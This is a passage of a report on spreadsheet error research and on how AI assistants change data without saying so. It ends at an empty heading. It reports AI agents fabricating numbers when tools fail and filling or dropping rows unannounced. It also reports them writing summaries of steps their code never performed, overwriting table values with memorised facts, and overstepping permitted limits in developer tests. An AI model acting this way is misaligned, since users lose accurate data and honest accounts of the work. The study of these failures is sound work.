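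### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the auditors counted as an error. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) re-examined the audits that Panko had collected. In the one by Davies and Ikin, four of the 19 sheets (21%) had major errors, but 14 (74%) had at least one error of some kind. In another audit, Clermont and colleagues classed 1,832 of 60,446 cells (3.0%) as errors, but only 241 cells (0.4% of the total) had quantitative errors, the kind that produce a wrong number.

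The number of errors an audit reports also depends on whether the auditor counts mistakes or affected cells. Each mistake in the 50 Dartmouth sheets affected ten cells on average, because people had copied the faulty formulas, so counting mistakes would give a tenth as many errors as counting cells.

The measured error rate can also depend on when in its development a spreadsheet is audited. Panko put the average cell error rate in field audits at 5.2%, based on 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of these came from a study by Lawrence and Lee, who reported that auditors raised "issues" with 6.9% of the unique formulas in the first version of a model. An issue is not necessarily an error, and the developers revised each model six times on average before it was complete. The average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3%. Powell and colleagues conclude that the published audits do not support a reliable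 estimate of the error rate, although every audit found errors.

Auditors also differ in how long they spend on each spreadsheet. In an early audit by Cragg and King, one person spent about two hours on each sheet and found errors in five of 20. The Dartmouth auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours per sheet, including time to record and classify the errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, compare this with PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam, where an audit of a moderately large spreadsheet typically took 25 to 75 hours. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the Dartmouth auditors missed many errors because they worked quickly and knew little about each sheet's purpose.

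For this reason, audit counts are usually read as lower bounds. If the Dartmouth auditors found 60% of the errors, about the share people find in laboratory inspections, the true cell error rate in the 50 sheets would be about 3% instead of 1.79%. The auditors also let some suspicious formulas pass because they could not be sure the formulas were wrong.

But auditors can also report errors that aren't there. In the second Dartmouth study, fewer than a third of the issues turned out to be errors once the researchers had spoken to the developers. Nobody could check with the developers of the first 50 sheets, so 1.79% is a lower bound only if the auditors were right about nearly all the cells they listed.

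In a short paper in the workshop volume *Software Engineering Methods in Spreadsheets* (Hermans, Paige and Sestoft, 2014), Panko writes that researchers rarely verify their audit methods and tend to refine them until they "feel good" about them. He recommends having several people inspect the same sheets independently and comparing their lists, which would give some idea of how many errors all of them had missed.

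### Errors people make when they build a sheet

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of not knowing how many errors a spreadsheet contains. In a development experiment, all participants build a spreadsheet from the same written problem, and the researchers compare the results with a model solution. One of the simplest problems, with a model solution of only 25 cells, is to prepare a bid to build a wall from lava rock or brick. Participants are given the wall's dimensions, the price of each material, the hourly wage, the cost of benefits, the profit margin and the labor required, which is a crew of two working three eight-hour days.

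In Panko's table of these experiments, 35% of undergraduates got the wall task wrong. Nearly half of their errors were in logic or typing. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* explains that in almost all the others, people left the number of workers, days or hours out of the labour cost calculation. A sheet with this error looks complete, and its total is a plausible price for a wall.

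Across the experiments in the table, about 1,000 people built 1,170 spreadsheets, and 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors. Most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells. The cell error rates for whole spreadsheets were at least 1% to 2%, and the lowest came from the wall problem, which was designed to be easy. A later compilation of 14 studies gives an average cell error rate of 3.9% for people working alone.

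Among business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience, 24% got the wall problem wrong, compared with 35% of those with little or no experience. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Panko thinks the similar cell error rates in the laboratory and the field suggest that both are roughly right. He adds that programmers make errors in about 2% to 5% of lines of code before testing. Powell and colleagues are more sceptical, because people in a laboratory build small sheets in one sitting, while organisations use theirs repeatedly and may correct them over time. The agreement is also fairly loose, since the choice of definition alone can more than double a field rate. Still, the experiments show that careful people regularly make errors in very small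 sheets and hand the sheets in without noticing.

### How many errors inspectors find

Finding errors is harder than avoiding them. People fill in roughly 95% to 99% of cells correctly, but *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and most had a small sheet and enough time.

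In the first of two early experiments by Galletta and colleagues, people found about 55% of the errors planted in spreadsheets. Certified accountants did slightly better than others. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than less experienced ones but found almost exactly the same share of errors. In the second experiment, people found about half of the errors, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers.

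In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) tested whether groups find more errors than individuals. Sixty students each inspected a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, then inspected it again in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. The groups improved only by combining what their members had already found, since no group found an error that all three members had missed when working alone. One group also missed an error that a member had found.

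The 83% is lower than it would be if the three people had missed errors independently. Each of them missed 37%, so all three would have missed the same error about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and a group would have found 95%. The groups actually missed 17%, more than three times as much. The likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the second and third inspectors tend to miss what the first one missed. These correlated errors limit how much an additional reviewer can contribute.

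The detection rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko gives rough figures of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the design of the whole model, such as a missing cost. The last figure is plausible because an inspector who checks each cell in turn sees only the cells that are there, not the ones that were left out.

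The figure for slips looks too optimistic for errors in data. Anderson, whose results Aurigemma and Panko reproduce, tested 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience. Only 32% noticed a typing error in the data, while 58% noticed that a formula left out a variable. An inspector can often tell from the surrounding labels what a formula should do, but without the source, they have no such clue that a plausible number is mistyped.

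Seeded errors may be easier or harder to find than those people make by accident. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 sheets that students had built for an earlier experiment. The sheets contained 97 genuine errors. Another 44 students inspected one sheet each, without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 54 of the 97, or 56%, which is close to the rates for seeded errors. They found 69% of execution errors, where the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly, and 48% of planning errors, where the idea itself was wrong.

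### Auditing programs compared with people

Auditing programs are attractive because they search every cell in seconds. Aurigemma and Panko tested two of them, Excel's built-in error checker and Spreadsheet Professional, on the same 97 errors. Five students ran both programs. The students already knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether the program had flagged each one in a way that might help an inspector. They were told to give the programs the benefit of the doubt.

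Five students judged two programs on 97 errors, and only five of the 970 judgements were positive. Aurigemma and Panko report this as a detection rate of 0.5%, which somewhat understates the programs' performance because all five students were judging the same two programs. The five positive judgements all came from one student and concerned different errors, so by the most generous count the programs found five of the 97 errors, or about 5%, compared with the 56% that people found. The journal version, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014), describes the programs' performance as very poor for every category of error.

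Spreadsheet Professional did much better in the Dartmouth audits. Auditors found 44% of the mistakes using its maps, another 34% using its tests, and only 18% by reading the remaining formulas. Powell and colleagues concluded that auditing software is far more effective than unaided reading.

Several differences between the studies help explain this. The Dartmouth auditors used the programs first, so by reading they could find only the errors the programs had left. They also counted hard-coding, which a program can recognise by a simple rule. Aurigemma and Panko did not test the maps, and 84% of the errors in their sheets were planning errors, which often leave no visible trace. Their sheets covered only two years, so they had few long runs of copied formulas in which an odd cell would stand out.

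Neither study establishes how well the programs find errors. The Dartmouth percentages are shares of the errors the auditors found, so they make the programs look better than they are if the auditors missed many planning errors. The students' sheets were much smaller and simpler than most business spreadsheets.

Even in the Dartmouth audits, Spreadsheet Professional's automatic tests flagged only 36% of the cells with errors, and 90% of their 62,719 flags pointed to cells that the auditors considered correct. Some tests were much more precise than others. Of the 316 flags for formulas that referred to blank cells, 285 marked a real reference error.

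Anderson's experiment shows how much the comparison depends on the error. Besides the 65 people, he tried 11 auditing programs on the same 15 seeded errors:

| Seeded error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| 25 typed instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% | 36% |
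| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers the wrong range of cells | 57% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

A number stored as text looks like any other number to most readers, but Excel leaves it out of a sum. A program can find these numbers just by checking each cell's type, but it has no rule for finding a mistyped number, because the wrong number is as valid as the right one.

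### Confidence and accuracy

People who build spreadsheets greatly underestimate their own errors. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) had 80 students build a two-year income forecast, alone or in groups of three, and then estimate the chance that they had made an error.

| | Average estimate | Sheets with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Students working alone | 18% | 86% |
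| Groups of three | 13% | 27% |

The groups' estimate was closer to the truth mainly because they made fewer errors. It was even lower than the estimate from students who worked alone. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got the task right, well over half raised their hands.

Experienced people also miss errors. In an experiment by Brown and Gould, nine experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. All nine left at least one error uncorrected, and 63% of the spreadsheets were wrong, yet on average the developers described themselves as "quite confident". The students who inspected spreadsheets alone in Panko's 1999 experiment were also overconfident.

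One explanation is that people see the errors they catch but not the ones they miss. In a second experiment by Panko, students estimated a 49% chance of an error before they started and a 38% chance after they finished. Some of that drop is reasonable, since people correct errors as they work. But each correction can also make them feel they are good at spotting errors, and so give them a reason to stop looking.

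In the same experiment, half of the students read a warning before they began, which gave the percentage of earlier participants who had got each task wrong. In this group, 25% built both of their spreadsheets correctly, compared with 7% of those without a warning. The groups had only 28 and 27 students, so these percentages represent about seven people and two. In a later experiment by Goo, which Panko describes in the volume edited by Hermans and colleagues, feedback reduced overconfidence somewhat but did not significantly reduce errors.

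Appearance also affects confidence. Reithel and colleagues showed people four spreadsheets, which were either short or long and either well or poorly formatted. People trusted the long, well-formatted one far more than the other three, although a longer sheet has more places for an error.

The most common check is to look over the results and see whether they seem reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after a popular remedy for colds that doesn't work. According to his 2006 paper, experiments have shown that people checking by eye often overlook even large errors. He still recommends the check because it takes almost no effort, but only alongside other checks.

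### How far this applies to silent data changes

The errors in these studies are mostly formula errors that people made one at a time. Excel's date conversion changes values instead of formulas, and does so wherever an entry looks like a date. An error rate of 1% to 5% per formula cell therefore can't be used to estimate how many values a program has altered, and changes made by AI assistants need to be measured separately.

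The poor results of auditing programs may not carry over to automatic conversions either. These programs do badly when an error leaves no trace, but an automatic conversion often leaves an obvious trace. In the larger gene-name scan, only about 1% of the files that the script flagged were false alarms, compared with 90% of Spreadsheet Professional's flags. The first figure counts files and the second counts individual flags. The tasks also differed, because the script looked for a few known forms in columns where they did not belong.

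This advantage disappears if the change has no recognisable form. Suppose an AI assistant counts everyone with an account as a customer, when the user meant only people who had bought something. Every cell in the result looks normal and every formula may be consistent. The mistake is much like a planning error, which the auditing programs almost never flagged and people found about half the time.

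The finding that people miss a large share of errors is more likely to carry over to reviews of an AI assistant's work. It holds for seeded and accidental errors, for novices and experienced users, and for proofreading, where people miss about a third of the more complex spelling errors. The exact 60% figure may not carry over, since people reviewing an assistant's work face different errors and may look less carefully. Reviewers' confidence is likely to be just as poor a guide, particularly when the assistant returns a long, neatly formatted file.

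Someone who gives a file to an AI assistant has an advantage over the inspectors in these experiments, who had no correct version of the sheet and so had to judge each cell on its own merits. The user can keep the original and search for changes instead of errors.

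## How AI assistants change data without saying so

Most of the changes that AI assistants make to data look like improvements. A misspelt name gets its usual spelling, a blank cell gets a value, and a column with three date formats comes back with one. If the assistant mentions the change, the user can accept or reject it. The documented cases in which a user could easily miss the change fall into six groups:

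| Mechanism | Example with a customer file | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a value with a familiar fact | The city of a company's branch becomes the city of its head office | A plausible city |
| Normalising formats | Phone numbers lose their country codes | A tidier column |
| Dropping or filling rows | Customers with no recorded age get the average age | A column without blanks |
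| Choosing a scope, join or average | "Typical order" becomes the mean, though a few huge orders inflate it | A single number |
| Inventing data when a source is missing | Exchange rates come from the model's memory because a download failed | A complete table |
| Reporting a step that the code did not perform | The summary lists the removal of test accounts, but the code kept them | A reassuring summary |

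Comparing a file with the original can reveal altered cells or rows, but not a badly chosen average or a false summary, because those leave the data intact.

### Replacing a value with a familiar fact

Yang and colleagues tested what language models do when a table they are cleaning conflicts with facts from their training. They took 57 films whose directors the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro could name, and replaced each director's name with that of another real director. The row for *Taken* (2008), for example, listed Stanley Kubrick instead of Pierre Morel. The answer key contained the same false name, so the correct action was to leave it unchanged. They also replaced the original name in related columns, so that nothing in the table identified the film's actual director.

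In each prompt, the researchers gave the model 20 rows, three with a false director, and asked for a list of corrections. In the ordinary prompt, they told the model to clean the table and preserve correct cells, but didn't specify whether to trust the table or outside knowledge. In a second prompt, they told it to give the table priority over real-world knowledge. As a control, they replaced the film titles in the same rows with invented ones, so *Taken* became *Drikel Jouiou*.

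The researchers tested four commercial models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each model, they counted only the films whose real director the model had named when asked separately.

| Model | Real director restored, ordinary prompt | Real director restored, table has priority | Any change of director under an invented title, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 (68%) | 12 of 57 (21%) | 2 of 57 |
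| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 (93%) | 0 of 57 (0%) | 7 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 (98%) | 23 of 57 (40%) | 14 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 (100%) | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (open) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 5 of 52 (10%) | 0 of 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 18 of 56 (32%) | 15 of 56 (27%) | 2 of 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (open) | 38 of 55 (69%) | 35 of 55 (64%) | 2 of 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (open) | 37 of 53 (70%) | 32 of 53 (60%) | 0 of 53 |

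Giving the table priority helped the commercial models a great deal but made little difference to the open ones. Only GPT-6.1-Sol stopped restoring real directors completely. Larger models were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model restored 13% of the directors under the ordinary prompt, while the two larger ones restored about 70%.

When the titles were invented, no model changed the false director to the real one, so the familiar title must have triggered those rewrites. Some models changed the director in other ways, which memory of the film can't explain. Qwen3.8-Max altered 14 of the 57 names under the ordinary prompt and three when the table had priority.

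The researchers gave hospitals and breweries false locations in the same way, but models restored the real cities much less often. Under the ordinary prompt, no model restored the real city for more than 4.2% of the hospitals it knew or 14% of the breweries. This may be because the other location details in the row agreed with the false city. The high rates for film directors do not represent how often models overwrite facts in general.

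The conflict is also artificial. Few people deliberately keep a list of films with false directors, and most users would want Stanley Kubrick removed from the row for *Taken*. Nothing in the ordinary prompt suggested otherwise, so the 68% to 100% result reflects the model's tendency to restore familiar facts rather than how often it disobeys. The results with the second prompt are more worrying because that prompt explicitly told the model not to make such corrections.

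Yang and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini, and they ran the commercial models with reasoning off or set low. The models returned their corrections as a list, which a user could read. A correction becomes silent when the software applies the list and shows the user only the cleaned table.

### Normalising formats

A model may reformat a column in some rows and not in others. In the film table that Yang and colleagues used, large numbers had commas, as in 12,345, while the answer key had the same numbers without them. The prompt did not mention commas. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removed them from 2 of 768 numbers when the films had their real names, and from 90 of the same 768 when the films had names made of nonsense syllables. The researchers had split the table into 50 batches, and all 90 changes were in seven of them.

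Leaving the commas alone or removing them all would have been reasonable. A column with both forms is worse, because some programs read 12,345 as text and 12345 as a number. A user who looked at the top of the file might see only one form.

In a table of craft beers, some cells ran the city and state together, as in "San Francisco CA". Qwen3.8-Max split 122 of 127 such cells when the names were real, but only 82 when they were nonsense. The other seven models showed no significant effect of this kind. The cleaning system TabClean has a model write a program instead of editing cells, so splitting off the state does not depend on whether the city is familiar. It scored perfectly on this table with both real and invented names.

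### A benchmark with damaged answers

Researchers usually score data-cleaning systems by comparing their output with a reference table of supposedly correct values. The Rayyan benchmark, for example, lists 1,000 biomedical articles. Yang and colleagues found that some of its reference values look like spreadsheet conversions.

| Field | Value to clean | "Correct" value in the reference |
|---|---|---|
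| Date | 1/1/13 | 1/13/01 |
| Pages | 70-6 | Jun-70 |
| ISSN (a journal's identifier) | Mar-22 | 22-Mar |

The two versions of the table differ in 948 cells, and 722 of these are dates that follow the pattern in the first row. The researchers looked up a sample of the articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found matches for 44 of the dates. The year in the version labelled dirty agreed with PubMed in 42 of these cases, while the year in the reference disagreed in 43. This is good evidence but not proof that the reference is wrong, because the benchmark does not fully document what its date field records. Across all types of error, the researchers estimate that about 95% of the reference values in the differing cells disagree with PubMed.

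A cleaner therefore scores well on Rayyan by damaging dates. Of the 461 repairs TabClean received credit for, 434 (94%) reproduced the date conversion. Its program probably included the conversion because TabClean had 150 labelled rows to work from. In another case, a spreadsheet had apparently treated the ISSN 0003-3022 as March of the year 3022 and shortened it to Mar-22. DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed Mar-22 to 0003-3022, which matches the PubMed record, but got no credit.

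This is the same kind of damage as in the gene lists, but here the damaged data had become the standard for judging repairs. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a cleaner preserves data, unless someone has checked which edits the benchmark counted as correct. Damaged data can also become the standard in an office if a user gives an assistant a few "clean" example rows from a file that a spreadsheet has already converted.

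### Dropping rows and filling gaps

Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, planted errors in three public datasets and had four models clean them to improve a prediction program trained on the data. In a table of hotel bookings, the researchers had blanked 70% of the entries for Portugal in 2016 and 2017. The intact rows from 2015 showed that Portugal was the most common country, but in all but one run the models filled the blanks with "Other".

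Filling in "Portugal" would also have been a guess, though a better one. With "Other" in every gap, a count of guests by country is still too low for Portugal, and the reader can no longer tell from blank cells that data is missing.

Researchers altered the fish figures for 11 countries in a table of meat consumption. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly treated high fish consumption in some landlocked countries as suspicious, but it then multiplied every value above 15 by an arbitrary factor of 0.3 for six countries. Only two of the six, Afghanistan and Nepal, were among the 11. Any genuine high value for Laos or Uganda would have shrunk by 70%, while the false figures for Chad and Mali stayed in the table.

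Bendinelli and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed. They also did not measure whether the models told the user about such choices. Their examples show how the mechanism works but not how common it is today.

More recent assistants also leave out data. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people with no training or experience in making charts as they used ChatGPT to chart data on films or cars, in 60 sessions. The researchers then gave the opening prompts from all 60 sessions to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude often left out data points without saying so. It omitted film genres with very few films, cars with a horsepower of zero, and a year with only five entries.

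A horsepower of zero almost certainly stands for a missing value, so leaving those cars out is sensible. The chart's reader still needs to know what was left out, especially the small film genres, because someone choosing genres to invest in might be looking for them. Lee and colleagues do not say how many charts had such gaps. Gemini explained its choices more often than Claude did, but it also excluded some film genres without giving a reason.

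### Choosing a scope, a join or an average

Many requests don't specify the whole calculation. In the study by Lee and colleagues, two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over the years, but the charts showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one participant and added them up for the other.

If studios release 10 films at $50 million each in one year and 40 films at $30 million each in a later year, the average budget falls from $50 million to $30 million, while the total rises from $500 million to $1.2 billion. A chart titled "film budgets over time" could accurately show either the average or the total.

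ChatGPT often presented only the result of such calculations. When participants left most decisions to it, its responses averaged 0.32 inconsistent analysis choices, compared with 0.14 when participants specified or questioned the chart. Participants often didn't realize there had been a choice. They rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 on average, and the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data in all 60 sessions.

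A join, which combines two tables by matching their rows, can lose or duplicate records. Yan and colleagues describe a data agent that lost a whole year of data by using an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables. They found that 405 of 580 failed runs by this agent had produced wrong results that looked normal.

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a case in which data changed without an error message. The task was to average an index of geomagnetic activity over three files of hourly measurements. The files had no column names, so pandas treated the first row of measurements as the names. A later join produced a table 260 times too large. A check on the number of rows caught the problem, but without it the program would have gone on to calculate an average from that table.

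Agents can also widen a search when a narrow one fails. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of agents that query online data services, includes a run in which a model searched twice with the filter "engineering", then left the filter out and got back 42.6 million rows. A reader could not tell from the row count alone that the filter was gone. Most responses in the study expressed some caution, however, so the study does not show that agents routinely present failed searches as findings.

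### Inventing data when a source is missing

An agent that cannot get the data it needs may report the problem or produce an answer anyway. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately caused failures in 2,100 runs by four agents. Sometimes the agent could not open a file, and sometimes it received only part of the data. The agents gave the right answer in 46% of runs, reported the failure or gave no result in 37%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17%. This last share ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model.

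The type of failure mattered more than the model:

| What happened to the data | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent received only part of them | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The service required a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| The system refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run with partial data, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported $32,000 as "total revenue across all rows". The true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, although every number in the sum was real and only the phrase "across all rows" was false. The agent had no error message to report, and in 91% of the runs where data came back incomplete or garbled, it repeated the request at most once.

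The 38.3% rate of false answers with partial data is probably too low for data that really are incomplete. In 84 of the 307 runs in which the researchers triggered this fault, it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. Telling the agent never to make up values reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. The instruction can't help if the agent has not detected that data are missing.

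In other cases, the AI invents the data. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for the earth sciences that, during early development, published made-up climate averages and lookup tables with high confidence and falsely cited real datasets as their source. In several tasks from *PRBench* (2026), which has agents reproduce physics papers, the agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow code, and then delivered fabricated numbers in the required file format. In one task, the results were wrong by orders of magnitude, but the file would still have passed a check for the right columns.

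A model can also add a single value from memory to an otherwise sound answer. An agent in *From FAIR to AWARE* stated that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but it was not in the supplied data. In the finished text, it looked the same as the numbers that came from the data.

### Reporting steps that the code did not perform

Users often judge a result by the assistant's explanation, but a model writes the explanation and the code separately, and the two may not agree. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* measures this with 100 questions about databases. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, to answer each one. In one version of the test, it first wrote a short summary of the steps it planned to take. Of the 100 queries, 83 ran without an error, but the answer agreed with both the query and the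 summary in only 67 cases. For about 16 questions, therefore, the query ran without an error even though the answer, query and summary did not all agree.

The paper also covers right answers that came from wrong calculations. For example, a query might fail to exclude trial accounts and still return the right region because those accounts happened not to affect the ranking. The test compared each query with a reference query and marked it invalid if a filter, join or other step did not match.

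| What the model wrote | Right answers out of 100 | Right answers with an invalid query |
|---|---|---|
| The query only | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| A summary, then the query | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| A structured plan, then the query | 24 | 11 (46%) |

A user who checked only the answers would have accepted all of these, and the faulty queries could give wrong results if the data changed. The percentages probably overstate the problem, because the automatic checker could reject a valid query that was written differently from the reference. With only 20 right answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 77%, so the test does not show that a summary or a plan makes any difference. The test also covers only one fairly weak model, and its low scores are little evidence of how the best current systems perform.

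Sometimes the model gets no sign that a step failed. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a test in which agents searched a database of 415 contacts. If an agent filtered by a field that did not exist, the database software ignored the filter and returned all 415 records. The agent then treated the full list as the filtered one. The researchers found this fault while auditing their own test software and discarded the affected runs.

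The software around the model can also record work that never took place. Wu describes a personal assistant that wrote a weekly review of the user's notes. When the request to the language model failed, a simple backup script filled the review with leftover headings, but the status file still recorded the model's step as complete. The reviews looked plausible enough that the problem went unnoticed for weeks.

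In another incident, error messages such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" appeared in place of the notes, and the model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. Wu's evidence comes from a single system that he built and ran, so it shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

This kind of error can occur even when the result is visible. When Lee and colleagues tested Claude, some charts failed to load or came up empty. The text accompanying one of them still referred to "the strong downward slope you see".

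### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card describing how they tested each major model. Two sets of figures from 2026 suggest that newer models report their work more accurately and go beyond their instructions less often.

The June 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test of whether the model summarises its own coding work honestly. According to an analysis by the firm Digital Applied (2026), 4.6% of the summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at the lower rate, about one summary in 22 would be dishonest, which would matter to someone who relies on them every day.

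The same card covers failures in Anthropic's daily use of the model. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that this part draws on 886 real sessions and describes six recurring patterns. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Either failure could let a wrong value into a data file.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

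Critics doubt that this result carries over to ordinary work. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in more realistic work settings, the newer model misbehaved only two to three times less often than the older one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

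These tests cover code and agents that overstep their limits, not data in tables. They support the view that the problem is shrinking, but they don't measure how often current assistants fill in blanks or drop records without mentioning it.

### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Excel's date conversions follow a fixed rule, so a script can search thousands of files for the results. A model's choices are much less regular. In the film table that Yang and colleagues used, 190 rows gave three consecutive years instead of one, such as "2007 2008 2009", and the middle year was right in 88% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year in 91% of the rows when the films had their real names. When the researchers replaced the names with invented English ones and left the years unchanged, it was right in only 18% and tended to pick the first year.

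A test on a well-known public dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how the same assistant will treat a private customer list. An assistant can even treat two batches of one file differently, as happened with the commas. A user who finds one altered cell can't assume that the assistant altered all similar cells, or that it altered only similar ones.

| | Type inference in a spreadsheet | Direct edits by a model |
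|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change | The form of the entry | The entry, the rest of the prompt and the model's training |
| The same entry elsewhere in the file | Changes in the same way under the same settings | May change differently or stay as it is |
| What the result looks like | Often out of place, such as a date among gene names | Usually a normal value for that column |
| How to search for it | By its form | By comparison with the original |

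The model's changes are also harder to spot than a spreadsheet's. A date in a column of genes is obviously wrong, but "Pierre Morel" in the row for *Taken* looks more correct than the original entry. A check against a film database would pass every row that the model had rewritten and flag only the false directors that it had correctly left in place.

The contrast is weaker when the assistant writes a program and the harness runs it. The program that shrank the fish figures applied one rule to six named countries, and anyone who read it could see which values it would change. The model still used its judgement to choose the rule, but once written, the rule was as fixed as Excel's. Such a program can do more damage than a few stray edits, as the date conversions in Rayyan show, but the damage is regular and so easier to find and undo.

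### When the correction is right

Many unrequested corrections are right, and users want them. Besides the false directors, Yang and colleagues gave some films a title with one wrong letter, such as *Takun*, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored 91% of these titles. The reference table for a hospital benchmark lists Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in the wrong Alabama county. Three commercial models corrected the county in some rows, and the benchmark counted the corrections as errors. Bendinelli and colleagues found that even models from 2024 and early 2025 could correct mistakes visible within a single row. The models did best on a list of *Titanic* passengers in which the researchers had marked some women as male, although their names included "Miss" or "Mrs".

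An assistant that never used outside knowledge would be worse at these tasks. When a table's entry for a famous film differs from a model's answer, the table may well be wrong more often than the model. The test with false directors can't show which is wrong more often, because the researchers defined the table's entries as correct.

The argument is much weaker for data the model has never seen, which includes most of what people keep in private files. Yang and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they found damaged names and addresses in the hospital table, and separately on how well they repaired them. With real hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.0 for finding the errors and 0.88 for repairing them. With names made of nonsense syllables, it scored 0.73 for finding them but only 0.16 for repairing them. Nonsense names are an extreme case, and with invented names built from English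 words the repair score was 0.50. In unfamiliar data, the model could often tell that a value was damaged but not work out the correct one. In those cases, noting that the value looked wrong would have been more useful than replacing it.

A correction can be factually right and still spoil the data. A historian transcribing a register needs to keep the clerk's spelling mistakes, and an auditor needs the figures the company actually reported. An assistant often can't tell from the file alone whether the user wants errors corrected, but it can list what it changed. If it changes the director of *Taken* from Stanley Kubrick to Pierre Morel and lists the change, a user who entered Kubrick on purpose can change it back, while one who wanted the correction has only one extra line to read.

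## How errors build up when an assistant edits a file many times

A user may ask an assistant to convert a ledger to euros, then split it by project, then sort it and add a column. Each edit starts from the file the previous one produced, so an error in the second edit becomes part of the input for the third. A wrong amount from an early edit looks no different from the correct amounts around it unless someone checks it against the original.

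*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors build up over repeated edits, using a test called DELEGATE-52. The three best models tested lost an average of 25% of a file's content over 20 edits.

### Scoring damage without an answer key

Grading an edited file normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and experts would need a long time to prepare one for every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. A model carries out the first instruction, then carries out the opposite instruction on the result in a new session with no record of the first. If it makes no mistakes, the final file has the same content as the original, so the original can serve as the correct version. The method comes from machine translation, where researchers translate a text into another language and back to see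 what has changed.

One of the test files is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into one file per expense category, then merges those files back into a single ledger in date order. Every entry should appear once, with its original date, amount and description. Suppose the original had 200 entries and the merged ledger has 196, or a payment of $45.10 has become $54.10. One of the two steps must have caused the damage, but comparing the two ledgers does not show which.

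For each field of work, the researchers wrote a program that breaks both files into their parts and compares them. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g costs nothing. The result is the reconstruction score, which runs from 0% to 100%. Each round trip takes two edits, so after k edits

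reconstruction score = similarity(original file, file after k/2 round trips).

A score of 80% means that the file lost a fifth of its content as weighted by the scoring program, not necessarily that a fifth of its cells are wrong. The researchers needed a separate program for each field because general similarity measures, including a language model acting as judge, agreed only moderately with these scores.

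### Results after 20 edits

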